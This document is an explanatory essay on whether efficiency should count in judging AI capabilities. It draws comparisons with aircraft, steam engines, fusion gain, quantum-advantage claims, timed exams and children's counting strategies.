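# Should efficiency count when judging what an AI system can do?

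## What is the disagreement about?

A capability is something an AI system can reliably do when given a task under stated conditions. Efficiency is the result it obtains per unit of a named resource, such as time, money or computation. Some systems are quite capable but very inefficient. A chess program may search millions of positions to find a move that a strong player finds after considering a few. A language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions and write code) may fail at a programming problem hundreds of times before one attempt passes the tests. The result is correct in both cases, but the steps leading to it use a lot of resources, are unfamiliar, or both.

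Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much efficiency matters when judging what an AI system can do. Some hold that reliably producing correct results shows competence however the system does it, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Others hold that efficiency is part of competence or intelligence, so a system that succeeds by brute force, trying very many possibilities with little selection among them, has shown less than its score suggests. The dispute affects how a test score should be interpreted by a company choosing a model, or by a regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm.

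### Five ways to multiply 47 by 36

The product of 47 and 36 is 1692. Suppose five systems all give that answer.

- One uses long multiplication: 47 × 6 is 282, 47 × 30 is 1410, and together they make 1692.
- One starts at zero and adds 47 thirty-six times.
- One holds a table of every product of two two-digit numbers, 8,100 entries in all, and reads off the right entry.
- One writes a one-line program, which a computer runs.
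- One guesses until a checker says yes. The checker might divide each guess by 36 and see whether 47 comes out.

Products of two-digit numbers range from 100 to 9,801, so a system that guesses within that range without repeating a guess needs about 4,850 guesses on average and 9,702 at most. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell the five systems apart.

### The argument and its critics

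The case for ignoring the route fits into three lines.

1. A capability is a reliable power to bring about a result.
2. The route a system takes does not change whether the result comes about.
3. Therefore an indirect route does not cancel the capability.

Critics who think efficiency is part of what ability means deny premise 1. The AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, is the best known critic to hold this view about intelligence. These critics think all five systems could give the right product every time and still differ in what an evaluator should measure.

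Premise 2 has two separate sets of opponents. Some point out that how a system reaches its answers determines how it will do on cases nobody has tested. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries without a mistake, because he has seen all of these vases before and remembers their labels. He may fail on a new vase. They also cite a real case from 2019, in which McCoy and colleagues described the language model BERT as "right for the wrong reason". BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when the researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave wrong answers.

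The other opponents of premise 2 base their objection on a limit on computation rather than a theory of intelligence. If each of the five systems gets a hundred steps, the guesser finds 1692 about one time in a hundred, while long multiplication finishes with most of its steps unused. Under such a limit, the route affects whether a system gets the result.

A defender can repair premise 2 by restricting it to routes that are equally reliable, over the same range of cases, within the same budget. The restricted premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't apply to a route that fails on new cases or runs out of money. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement with people like Chollet over premise 1.

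### Wasteful and strange

People often complain that a machine's method is both wasteful and strange, but these are separate complaints. The first is about how many resources the method uses compared with another way to get the same result, and the second is about how its steps compare with those a person would take.

Adding 47 thirty-six times is inefficient compared with long multiplication, but it is a familiar method, since many children first meet multiplication as repeated addition. Trying all thousand settings on a three-dial lock after forgetting the code is also inefficient but familiar. A computer that stores numbers in binary can multiply 47 by 36 in a way that is strange but efficient. It can split 36 into 32 and 4, shift the binary digits of 47 left five places to get 1504 and two places to get 188, and add the results to get 1692. This takes only two shifts and one addition,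 though few people schooled in decimal arithmetic would think of doing it.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) imagine a similar case in which a model has learned a general method of addition that differs from the human one and may well outperform people. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny the model competence merely because its method is different. This answers the objection that the method is strange, but someone could fully accept their argument and still object to the resources the model uses.

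The terms used in AI testing sometimes capture half of this distinction. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system "human-level" if it matches human accuracy and "human-like" if it shows human patterns of error and uncertainty. Neither term describes the resources a system uses. A system can be human-level while using methods entirely unlike ours, or human-like but less accurate.

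The evidence that a system is strange also differs from the evidence that it is wasteful. Critics usually infer strangeness from odd mistakes, such as when an image classifier labels an overturned school bus as a snowplow. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, quotes one group who concluded from such errors that there is "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". Waste is measured by counting the steps a system takes or what it costs to run, and a system can be very wasteful without making any odd mistakes.

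### Efficient in what?

A claim about efficiency is incomplete unless the resource is specified. The resource is usually time, money, energy, storage or computation. Computation includes both what developers use to train a model and inference compute, which the trained model uses while working on a task. Sample efficiency is about how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill, and action efficiency is about how few moves a player needs to reach a goal in a game or other environment. Attempts are another resource, and they matter a great deal where a wrong answer does damage.

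The five multipliers rank differently depending on which column one reads.

| Route | Work after the question arrives | What must already be in place | Answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Four one-digit products and some adding | The one-digit times table and a procedure | 1 |
| Repeated addition | 36 additions | A procedure for adding | 1 |
| Stored table | One look-up | 8,100 products | 1 |
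| Short program | One line of code and a few machine operations | A computer and a programming language | 1 |
| Guess and check | About 4,850 guesses and checks on average | A checker | About 4,850 on average |

Of the five, the stored table takes the least work once the question arrives, but among the most beforehand, because somebody had to work out and store 8,100 products. Language models are similar. A journalism student interviewed for *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* took two and a half hours to write a news story, while an AI system produced three versions within seconds. But such a system learns from far more text than any student could read.

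Objections to how much data a language model needs are older than today's models. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) considered a device that picks each symbol based on the *k* symbols before it. With an alphabet of *D* symbols, there are up to *D*^*k* contexts, each with its own probabilities to estimate. For 26 letters and a space, a memory of five characters gives 27^5, or about 14.3 million contexts. Running the device takes very little computation, but teaching it would take what they called "a staggering amount of text", which they considered a serious objection to the device as a model of how people use language.

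### Competence and performance

Much of the argument about machines borrows a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky set out in 1965. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, he defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue belong to performance, and so does efficiency. A grammar assigns a structure to a sentence, but Chomsky left the question of how a speaker might work out that structure "in some practical or efficient way" to the theory of performance. On this view, a slow or laborious speaker may still know the language perfectly.

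The scheme does not, however, support ignoring the route to an answer altogether. Miller and Chomsky had already compared two devices that do exactly the same sums. One contains the rules of arithmetic but has too little working memory for larger sums, while an engineer built the other to do only the original sums. If both get more memory, the device with the rules improves without further instruction, but the other needs a redesign. Only the device with the rules has competence in their sense, although no observer could have told the two apart on the original sums. A person who cannot multiply 47 by 36 mentally but can do it at once on paper is like the device with the rules. Under their distinction, then, a shortage of resources does not count against competence, but how the device works inside still matters.

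Firestone applied the idea to machines using an example from developmental psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They seem to drop toys because of poor motor control. Machines and people also run on hardware of different speed and capacity, so they may behave differently even if their underlying abilities are the same, and equal scores need not mean equal ability.

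Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence without the word "knowledge", which is contentious when applied to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, which they take to include enough computation. One of their examples is an experimental language model that can rework its internal state many times before it answers. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who made mini lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model already had the competence and that its early failure reflected a computational bottleneck.

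That seems a fair reading for a few dozen extra rounds of the same process, but the example doesn't show whether it would still be fair after a million.

### If the model "tried"

Harding and Sharadin offer the most explicit definition of a model's capability. They begin with a simpler one, which they think most people who build and test models already accept. On this simpler definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of drawing an answer from the model's probabilities. For Kevin, they include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase.

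This simpler definition counts coincidental success as a capability. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their definition, a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions and across a range of questions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without implying anything about will or effort.

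They also propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do the task. Its output should change when 23 is changed to 24, but stay the same when the plus sign is replaced with the words "the sum of". The model instructed to print 57 fails the first check. An evaluator discards every output that fails and measures how often the rest are correct.

The definition does not require a particular method. In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin allow that it would be fair to call Kevin able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, or had a rule of thumb that worked on all of them. They rule out a method that gives the right answer here but would give the wrong one elsewhere.

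The definition's phrase "some set of background conditions" sets no limit on the resources used. Kevin's viewing time is one of those conditions, so he meets the definition whether he needs a minute or a year to succeed. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by judging each under the conditions that suit it best, so two models could be rated equal even if one uses a thousand times the resources.

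Let *r*(*b*) be the share of questions a system gets right with a budget of *b*. Their definition requires *r*(*b*) to be high for at least one *b*, but a person with a fixed budget *b*₀ cares about *r*(*b*₀). If the budget is a number of guesses, the guesser in the multiplication example has *r*(*b*) = *b*/9,702. It gets 1% right with 97 guesses and 95% with 9,217, so whether it is reliable depends on which budget the evaluator has in mind.

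Harding and Sharadin leave two places where efficiency could count. They distinguish a general ability from a "deployment-specific" one, for which the evaluator holds fixed whatever the real setting fixes. A spending cap would fit naturally among those conditions. In another footnote, they suggest that the computation needed to bring out a capability by further training might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. That measure would be reported alongside the capability and would not change the capability itself.

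It is also unclear what belongs to the system. Many current products combine a model with a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. Harding and Sharadin treat ordinary surrounding software as part of the background conditions, and especially complex software as making a new model. But even very simple software can multiply the cost of using a model by ten thousand. For example, a loop that requests ten thousand answers and keeps the one a checker accepts takes only a few lines of code.

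## How are other machines judged?

People who think it doesn't matter how a machine gets its results often point to the aeroplane. McDermott (1997) made the comparison in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, just after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott didn't consider the machine very intelligent, since it could only play chess, but he objected to people dismissing it because it searched "blindly".

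In a talk in Texas, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the sea whether or not we call that swimming. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, although both machines do what some animals do, by different means, so ordinary usage is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

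In the same talk, Dijkstra complained that fast computers give programmers "room galore for making a mess of it", and he hoped that business failures in Silicon Valley would teach people not to rely on "adhoccery and brute force". So his remark was not a defense of waste. Like McDermott's, it answers the complaint that a machine's method is strange. Whether the comparison also answers the complaint about waste depends on how people have treated wasteful machines.

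### Flight without flapping

In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), the English engineer George Cayley described the problem of flight as how to "make a surface support a given weight" by applying power to the resistance of the air. His description didn't mention flapping. Earlier builders had made machines with flapping wings because they wanted one mechanism to provide both lift and forward motion, as a bird's wing does. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Cayley saw that a suitably shaped wing could provide the lift while something else provided the thrust.

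Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* explains that flapping-wing aircraft failed largely for mechanical reasons. A bird's muscles pull, but an engine turns a shaft, and converting that rotation into a wing's complicated movements would almost certainly take gears or hydraulics too heavy to fly. A propeller uses the rotation directly.

Copying birds also held back aircraft that didn't flap. Until near the end of the First World War, most aircraft had thin wings with a hollow underside, like a bird's. These wings had no room for a deep internal beam, so designers braced them from outside with struts and wires. This is why the biplane became dominant. When designers tried a flat underside, overall performance improved and the wing could support itself.

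In the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird*, John Lienhard concluded that imitating birds had kept people on the ground for a long time, and that nobody had yet made a workable ornithopter, an aircraft that flies by flapping its wings. Engineers at the University of Toronto have since come close. In 2006 their engine-driven machine took off with help from a small jet, flew for 14 seconds and crashed. In 2010 a human-powered version with a 32-metre wingspan needed a car to tow it at the start, then covered 145 metres in 19.3 seconds. Critics disputed the second flight because the data seemed to show the machine losing speed and total energy, as it would if it were partly gliding.

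Aeroplanes therefore fly much better than the machines that most resemble birds, but they are still less efficient than some birds. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on the distance covered per unit of energy, and on that distance multiplied by the mass moved. Four of the eleven are shown here.

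| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The figures for the 747 come from a short calculation by Fernandez (2020). The plane burns 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, and each kilogram holds about 44 megajoules, so the plane uses 474 megajoules per kilometre. The first column gives a range because the plane's mass varies from about 184 tonnes when empty to a maximum of 397 tonnes at take-off.

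When efficiency takes account of the mass moved, the albatross is roughly two to eight times as efficient as the 747. Some of its lead may come from the wind, whose energy AI Impacts left out. If only distance per unit of energy matters, the butterfly is far ahead. It flies at least 100 kilometres on one kilojoule, while the 747, which carries 400 people, moves about two millimetres. People agree that the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane flew, even though it was about one-fiftieth as efficient as an albatross by the first measure, using the middle estimates.

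It is possible to put birds and aircraft on one scale because the same physics governs both. In *Planes II*, the physicist David MacKay builds a simple model in which a flyer has to push against two forces. One is ordinary drag, which grows with speed. The other comes from throwing air downwards to stay up, and it shrinks with speed because a faster flyer meets more air each second. The total force at speed *v* is

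*F* = ½ *c* ρ *A*ₚ *v*² + ½ (*mg*)² / (ρ *v*² *A*ₛ)

where *c* is the drag coefficient, ρ the density of the air, *A*ₚ the flyer's frontal area, *A*ₛ roughly the square of its wingspan, and *mg* its weight. The total is smallest at the speed where the two terms are equal. At that speed it comes to

*F* = *mg* √(*c* *A*ₚ / *A*ₛ)

In the model, the energy needed to move each kilogram one kilometre depends on the flyer's shape and on how efficiently its engine or muscles turn fuel into work, but not on its size or whether it flaps its wings. The model gives a best speed of 540 miles per hour for a 747 and 32 for an albatross, both close to their real cruising speeds. Their lift-to-drag ratios are also similar, at 18 for an early 747 and 20 for an albatross.

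The model predicts that well-fuelled birds and planes should have about the same maximum range, roughly 13,000 kilometres. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) lists the longest known non-stop flight by an animal as 11,570 kilometres, flown by a bar-tailed godwit, and the maximum range of a 747-400 as 13,450 kilometres.

Efficiency did matter to whether people could fly at all, but the tightest constraint was weight. Cayley reckoned that a Boulton and Watt steam engine burned only about 5½ pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, but it was too heavy for flying because it needed a lot of water and a structure strong enough to withstand the pressure of the atmosphere. He proposed a lighter engine and accepted that it would burn twice as much fuel. He had also heard of an engine running on oil of tar that would need to weigh no more than 50 pounds for one horsepower. Its makers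 had given it up because its fuel cost about eight times as much as a steam engine's. That expense was a good reason not to use it in a factory, but a flying machine might have needed an engine that light.

### Why mines bought an engine that wasted 99% of its fuel

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712 to pump water. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam passed the motion to a pump in the mine.

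Engineers compared steam pumping engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. John Smeaton collected figures for fifteen Newcomen engines and found an average duty of 5.59 million. Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, converts this into a modern efficiency by assuming that each pound of coal held as much heat as average British coal does today. The heat in an 84-pound bushel was then equivalent to about 703 million foot-pounds of work, so the efficiency from coal to lifted water was 5.59 ÷ 703, or about 0.8%. Smeaton's own best version of the engine reached about 1.4%.

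Newcomen's engine was no more efficient than the steam pump that Thomas Savery had patented in 1698 (Carr puts both at about 0.8%), but it could do much more. It was much more reliable and could pump from much greater depths.

Mines could tolerate the Newcomen engine's waste because many of them produced coal. Allen (2010) explains in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that the engine used huge amounts of fuel, which was cheapest at a coal mine. He quotes John Desaguliers, a leading engineer of the time, who wrote in 1744 that collieries ran these engines on refuse coal "which would not otherwise be sold". Builders had put up more than a thousand Newcomen engines by 1800, and one near Bristol worked until 1900.

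The engine spread slowly in countries outside Britain, which had fewer coal mines, but not because people doubted that it worked. Allen, quoted in *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, says that it was "well known as the wonder technology of its day" and that buyers abroad could get the parts and hire English mechanics.

James Watt saw that Newcomen's engine wasted much of its heat because the cylinder had to heat up and cool down on every stroke, so a good deal of fresh steam condensed on cold metal. In 1765 he designed a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which let the cylinder stay hot. By 1792 one of his engines had a duty of 33 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, an efficiency of 4.7%. A bushel of coal would lift about 18,600 pounds of water from a mine 300 feet deep with the average Newcomen engine in Smeaton's sample, and 110,000 pounds with Watt's.

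A colliery with heaps of unsaleable coal gained little from this, and many kept their old engines. The metal mines of Cornwall had to bring coal in from elsewhere, so they readily became Watt's customers. His firm charged them a share of the money they saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine, which meant it needed a figure for the older engine's efficiency. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* says a committee tested two engines at a mine in Poldice in 1778, for comparison with Watt's, and found a duty of about 7 million. An engine with a duty of 33 million does the same work on about a fifth of the coal.

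Better engines also changed what people used steam for. Mill owners had been turning machinery by using steam pumps to lift water into a reservoir and then running it over a water wheel, which lost energy at each stage. In the 1780s Watt developed engines that turned a shaft directly. These depended on new gearing as well as lower fuel use, so coal savings only partly explain the change. The effect of fuel savings is clearer over the longer term. Allen shows that coal use in pumping engines fell from 44 pounds per horsepower-hour in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847, by which point the price of coal no longer decided whether an engine was profitable. Steam power could then spread to places without cheap coal.

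### When efficiency is the claim

People could tell whether Newcomen's engine pumped water without measuring the coal it burned. In some fields, though, the achievement is a ratio of output to input, so one can't state it without giving the input.

Fusion energy is one of these fields. Researchers can fuse hydrogen nuclei in fairly small laboratory devices, so fusion alone is not newsworthy. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 lasers heat a container holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. No laboratory experiment of this kind had previously achieved a gain above 1. In April 2025, another experiment there released 8.6 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.08, a gain of 4.1.

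The lasers, however, draw about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for each shot. The 2022 experiment returned about 1% of that energy and the 2025 experiment a little under 3%. Both ways of counting are correct. Physicists studying the reaction want to know whether the fuel released more energy than reached the target. A power company would care more about the energy drawn from the grid, but even that comparison overstates the usable output, because a power station would have to turn the heat into electricity. At one-third efficiency, a shot would have to release about 900 megajoules to replace what the lasers drew, roughly a hundred times the 2025 figure. The facility's main purpose is research for the US nuclear weapons programme, and its designers did not build its lasers to be efficient.

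Claims about the speed of a quantum computer need to include how long another machine would take to do the same task. In 2019 Google reported an experiment on a chip with 53 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The chip ran a random series of operations and produced strings of 53 ones and zeros, some more likely than others. The task was to draw a million such strings with roughly the right probabilities, which has little practical use but is very hard for an ordinary computer. The chip took about 200 seconds, and Google's researchers estimated that the most powerful supercomputer of the day would need 10,000 years.

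IBM, which had built that supercomputer, replied within days. It estimated that the machine could do the job in two and a half days, and more accurately, by using its disk storage as well as its memory, but it had not run the calculation. Even if IBM was right, Google's chip was still about a thousand times faster, though Google's figures had implied that it was more than a billion times faster.

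Better methods for ordinary computers then removed the rest of the quantum chip's speed advantage. In 2021 the physicists Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang reported completing the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. In 2024 another group in China used 1,432 graphics processors and finished about seven times faster than the quantum chip had.

In December 2024 Google said that its newer Willow chip had completed a larger version of the task in under five minutes, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would take 10²⁵ years. In October 2025 it reported a different calculation, whose result another quantum computer could check, and said that its machine had run it 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer would. As of 2026, the 2019 claim no longer stands, and Google's case depends on these later experiments. They can be challenged in the same way, because each compares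 a measured quantum run with an estimate for the best ordinary method that Google knew of.

### Function, usefulness and advantage

People judge machines on function, usefulness and advantage, and each calls for different evidence. A machine only has to perform a function to be credited with it. The Wright Flyer flew and Newcomen's engine pumped, although both were very inefficient. A machine is useful if someone can afford it, which depends on where it is and who is paying. Newcomen's engine could be a bargain at a colliery but a heavy expense in Cornwall. A machine has an advantage only if it is more efficient than a rival. Google's 2019 chip lost its advantage because other people wrote better programs for ordinary computers.

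By this standard, an AI system can fix software bugs if it does so reliably, even at ten times an engineer's cost. A company might still have no use for it, and advertising it as better than an engineer without mentioning the cost would be misleading.

But a function always comes with conditions. The pilot of the human-powered ornithopter could manage only 15 to 20 strong wing strokes, so whether the machine "can fly" depends on whether 19 seconds is long enough. Watt's engine could drive a pump but couldn't lift itself off the ground because, as Cayley saw, it was too heavy for its power. A limit on fuel, weight or time can stop an inefficient machine from doing a task at all, just as a limit of a hundred steps would usually stop the system that multiplies by guessing.

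### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People agree on how to test whether a machine flies. Even those who argued over the 2010 ornithopter agreed that the test was whether it kept up its height and speed under its own power. There is no such agreement about thinking. Anyone could check a claim that Deep Blue really plays chess by watching a game, but McDermott wrote that it thinks about chess. The comparison with an aeroplane supports his claim only if thinking, like flying, is judged by its result, which his opponents deny. The comparison shows that some abilities don't depend on how the result is produced, but it can't show that thinking is one of them.

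Dijkstra dropped the question of whether machines think, and for many purposes that works well. A hospital that wants to know whether a system reads X-rays correctly doesn't need to decide whether the system thinks. It does need to know how the system will do on X-rays it hasn't yet seen. Aircraft are also easier to predict in this way. MacKay's few equations give roughly the right cruising speed for both a jumbo jet and a seabird, so an engineer can predict much about a new wing before it flies. AI has no comparably reliable theory for predicting which new cases a system will get wrong, so researchers had to find BERT's failures by writing new examples.

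The comparison also assumes that the disputed word describes a function, as "flies" does. But "has reached a fusion gain above one" describes the ratio of fusion energy released to laser energy supplied, and extra laser energy can't make up for a poor ratio. If Chollet is right that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, calling a machine intelligent is more like claiming a fusion gain above one than like saying that an aeroplane flies.

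## How is human skill judged?

People only sometimes consider efficiency when they judge one another's abilities. A driving examiner doesn't ask how many lessons a candidate needed, but a restaurant wouldn't keep a cook who took three hours to make an omelette.

The psychologist Edwin Guthrie included efficiency in his definition of skill in 1952. A textbook extract, Human Kinetics' *the benefits of studying motor skills*, quotes him as defining skill as an ability to achieve a result "with maximum certainty and minimum outlay of energy, or of time and energy". Suppose a beginner thrashes across a swimming pool and a club swimmer glides across it. By Guthrie's definition the club swimmer is more skilled, even if both always reach the other side. Few people would conclude that the beginner can't swim, though, so the definition works better for comparing people's skill than for deciding whether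 they can do something at all.

Certainty and economy can also conflict. Suppose one typist produces 40 words a minute without errors, and another produces 80 with two errors in every hundred words. If finding and fixing each error takes ten seconds, the second typist still produces about 63 clean words a minute. If it takes forty seconds, the second typist produces about 39, slightly fewer than the first. Guthrie's definition doesn't determine which typist is more skilled unless someone specifies how much an error matters.

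### Speed tests and power tests

Test designers try to separate speed from accuracy. In Harold Gulliksen's classical definitions from 1950, a pure speed test has questions so easy that anyone could answer them all, but nobody has time to finish, so the score depends on how many a person gets through. A pure power test has no time limit, and its questions get steadily harder. Many real examinations mix the two. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* calls a test "speeded" if most people can't finish it in the time allowed but examiners still mark it for correctness.

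Early psychologists saw no harm in tests that mixed speed with accuracy because they believed both reflected the same underlying intelligence. Henderson (2004), in *The LSAT, Law School Exams and Meritocracy*, describes how later research undermined this belief. In one study of 93 people who took a widely used reasoning test, speed and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Reaction times on very simple tasks do correlate modestly with intelligence, but they are different from the pace at which someone works through hard questions.

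Henderson invents two candidates for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. Anderson attempts all 101 questions and gets 82 right. Benton reaches only 80 questions but gets 78 of them right. As time runs out, he guesses the other 21 and gets four right, so he receives the same score as Anderson. With enough time to finish, Benton would get about 98 right if he remained as accurate, while Anderson could improve only by checking his work.

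### What do time limits measure?

Comparing students who receive extra time with students who don't is a poor way to measure the effect of extra time, because the groups differ in other ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the extra time at random. Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes one run during the October 2000 SAT, an American college admissions test. Researchers divided a random sample of about 100,000 people into ten groups and gave each group a different version of a section that didn't count towards the final score. Some versions allowed 14%, 25% or 47% more time than usual.

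Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) used the same method in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, cutting the number of questions while keeping the section at 30 minutes. Giving students up to about 50% more time per question raised verbal scores by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30, on a scale from 200 to 800. Students with scores of 400 or lower gained nothing, presumably because they lacked knowledge rather than time.

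In the study *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, about 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. They scored significantly higher on average with 60 minutes, but self-described slow writers gained no more than the others. The scores were also related to other signs of writing ability in much the same way under both limits. The extra 20 minutes apparently improved the essays without changing what the test measured.

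Of the 26 studies of extended time in the University of Minnesota's *Accommodations Toolkit*, eleven found a benefit, three had mixed results and twelve found no significant effect. *Extra time in assessments*, a 2025 review by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, concludes that the effect depends on the test and on who takes it. According to the review, extra time works well when most students can do close to their best within the standard limit and only those with a relevant difficulty can't. If the limit holds nearly everyone back, giving more time to a few also gives them an advantage over the rest.

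In *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) propose giving everyone as much time as they need in written medical examinations, which in practice means about double the present limit. They cite repeated findings that students who finish last do as well on average as those who finish first, provided that nobody has to stop early. They also cite an experiment in which doctors in training all had the same amount of time to diagnose written cases. Those who saw signals suggesting that they were behind schedule made 37% more errors on average.

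Weiner and colleagues did find one study in which faster doctors were also more accurate. In it, 75 trainee doctors imagined seeing 25 emergency patients in 30 minutes, or 72 seconds each. Weiner and colleagues consider the situation implausible and point out that nobody tested how the slower doctors would have done with more time. But they accept time limits for practical tests of tasks such as treating a cardiac arrest, where a correct decision an hour later is no use to the patient. That kind of limit comes from the task itself, whereas the limit on a written exam often comes from the cost of the room and supervisors.

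### Extra time on the law school test

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, used to mark the scores of people who had received extra time, so law schools knew the conditions as well as the score. Dorf on Law's *The LSAC's Contempt for LSAT Takers with Disabilities* (2018) objects that this disclosed people's disabilities against their will and implied that their scores were suspect. A California agency sued in 2012, and the practice ended with a settlement in 2014. LSAC also began to approve more requests for accommodations, from 729 in 2012–13 to 3,000 in 2016–17, according to its *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance*.

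According to Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, people took 27,660 LSATs with special arrangements in 2024–25, up from 6,092 six years earlier. These made up about 16% of all tests. Nearly all the arrangements included extra time, most often 50% more. In each quarter of that year, the average score was between 154 and 158 with special arrangements and between 150 and 154 without them, on a scale from 120 to 180.

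Among people who took the test twice, the most common gain was about 2 points for those who had special arrangements both times and 7 points for those who had them only the second time. Kelly and Morgan warn against attributing these differences to the arrangements. People choose whether to apply for them and whether to retake the test, and a disability may have lowered the first scores of the second group.

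People disagree about what the higher scores obtained with extra time mean. Muller, in *Time Accommodations and the Predictive Value of LSAT Scores*, reports that students who had extra time tend to do worse in law school than their scores predict. Scores obtained with other accommodations, such as large print, are about as accurate as ordinary ones. Extra time may inflate the score. Another possible explanation is that law school exams are usually timed too, so a slow, accurate student may do worse on them than on an LSAT taken with enough time.

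Henderson's own data support the idea that speed affects both. He separated students' grades at two law schools by type of assessment. The table shows how closely each kind of grade correlated with LSAT scores and with undergraduate grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Law school assessment | LSAT, national school | Undergraduate grades, national school | LSAT, regional school | Undergraduate grades, regional school |
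|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed examination in class | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Take-home examination | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Paper | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

At the national school, the LSAT's correlation with law school grades was 78% lower for papers than for timed examinations, while the correlation between undergraduate and law school grades was 35% lower. Some of the LSAT's success in predicting law school grades therefore seems to come from speed. But Henderson didn't measure speed directly, and papers differ from examinations in other ways. Take-home examinations were rare at the regional school, so a few teachers' marking could have affected its figures.

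A similar gap weakens a 2015 study of medical students. It compared 449 students who had extra time on their admission test with 76,262 who did not, and found that the students with extra time passed later licensing examinations at lower rates. As Weiner and colleagues point out, the researchers didn't know how many of the 449 also had extra time on those later examinations. The study therefore can't show whether the group's pass rates were lower because the students knew less medicine or because some no longer had extra time.

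### Counting on fingers

Teachers of young children care how a child works out an answer, even when every answer is right. Asked for 3 + 5, a child may put up three fingers and then five more, and count all eight from one. Later she may start at five and count on "six, seven, eight", which psychologists call the min strategy because she counts only as many steps as the smaller number. Eventually she remembers that the answer is 8.

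For *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler watched children solve addition problems and asked them how they got each answer. Kindergartners, aged about five, remembered the answer on 16% of problems, first graders on 44% and second graders on 45%. The share of problems on which children counted everything from one fell from 22% in kindergarten to 1% in first grade and zero in second. Children used the min strategy, counting up from the larger number, on only 36% of problems, although earlier researchers had concluded from average solution times that young children generally used it.

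A child who counts on her fingers and gets the right answer can add, but a teacher still has good reasons to want her to learn a faster method. Suppose she makes a mistake on one in every hundred numbers she counts. If she works out 8 + 7 by counting from one to fifteen, she'll make no mistakes about 86% of the time. If she starts at eight and counts seven more, that rises to about 93%. Counting fewer numbers also leaves her more attention for longer problems. In long multiplication, a child who has to count out each part can easily lose her place.

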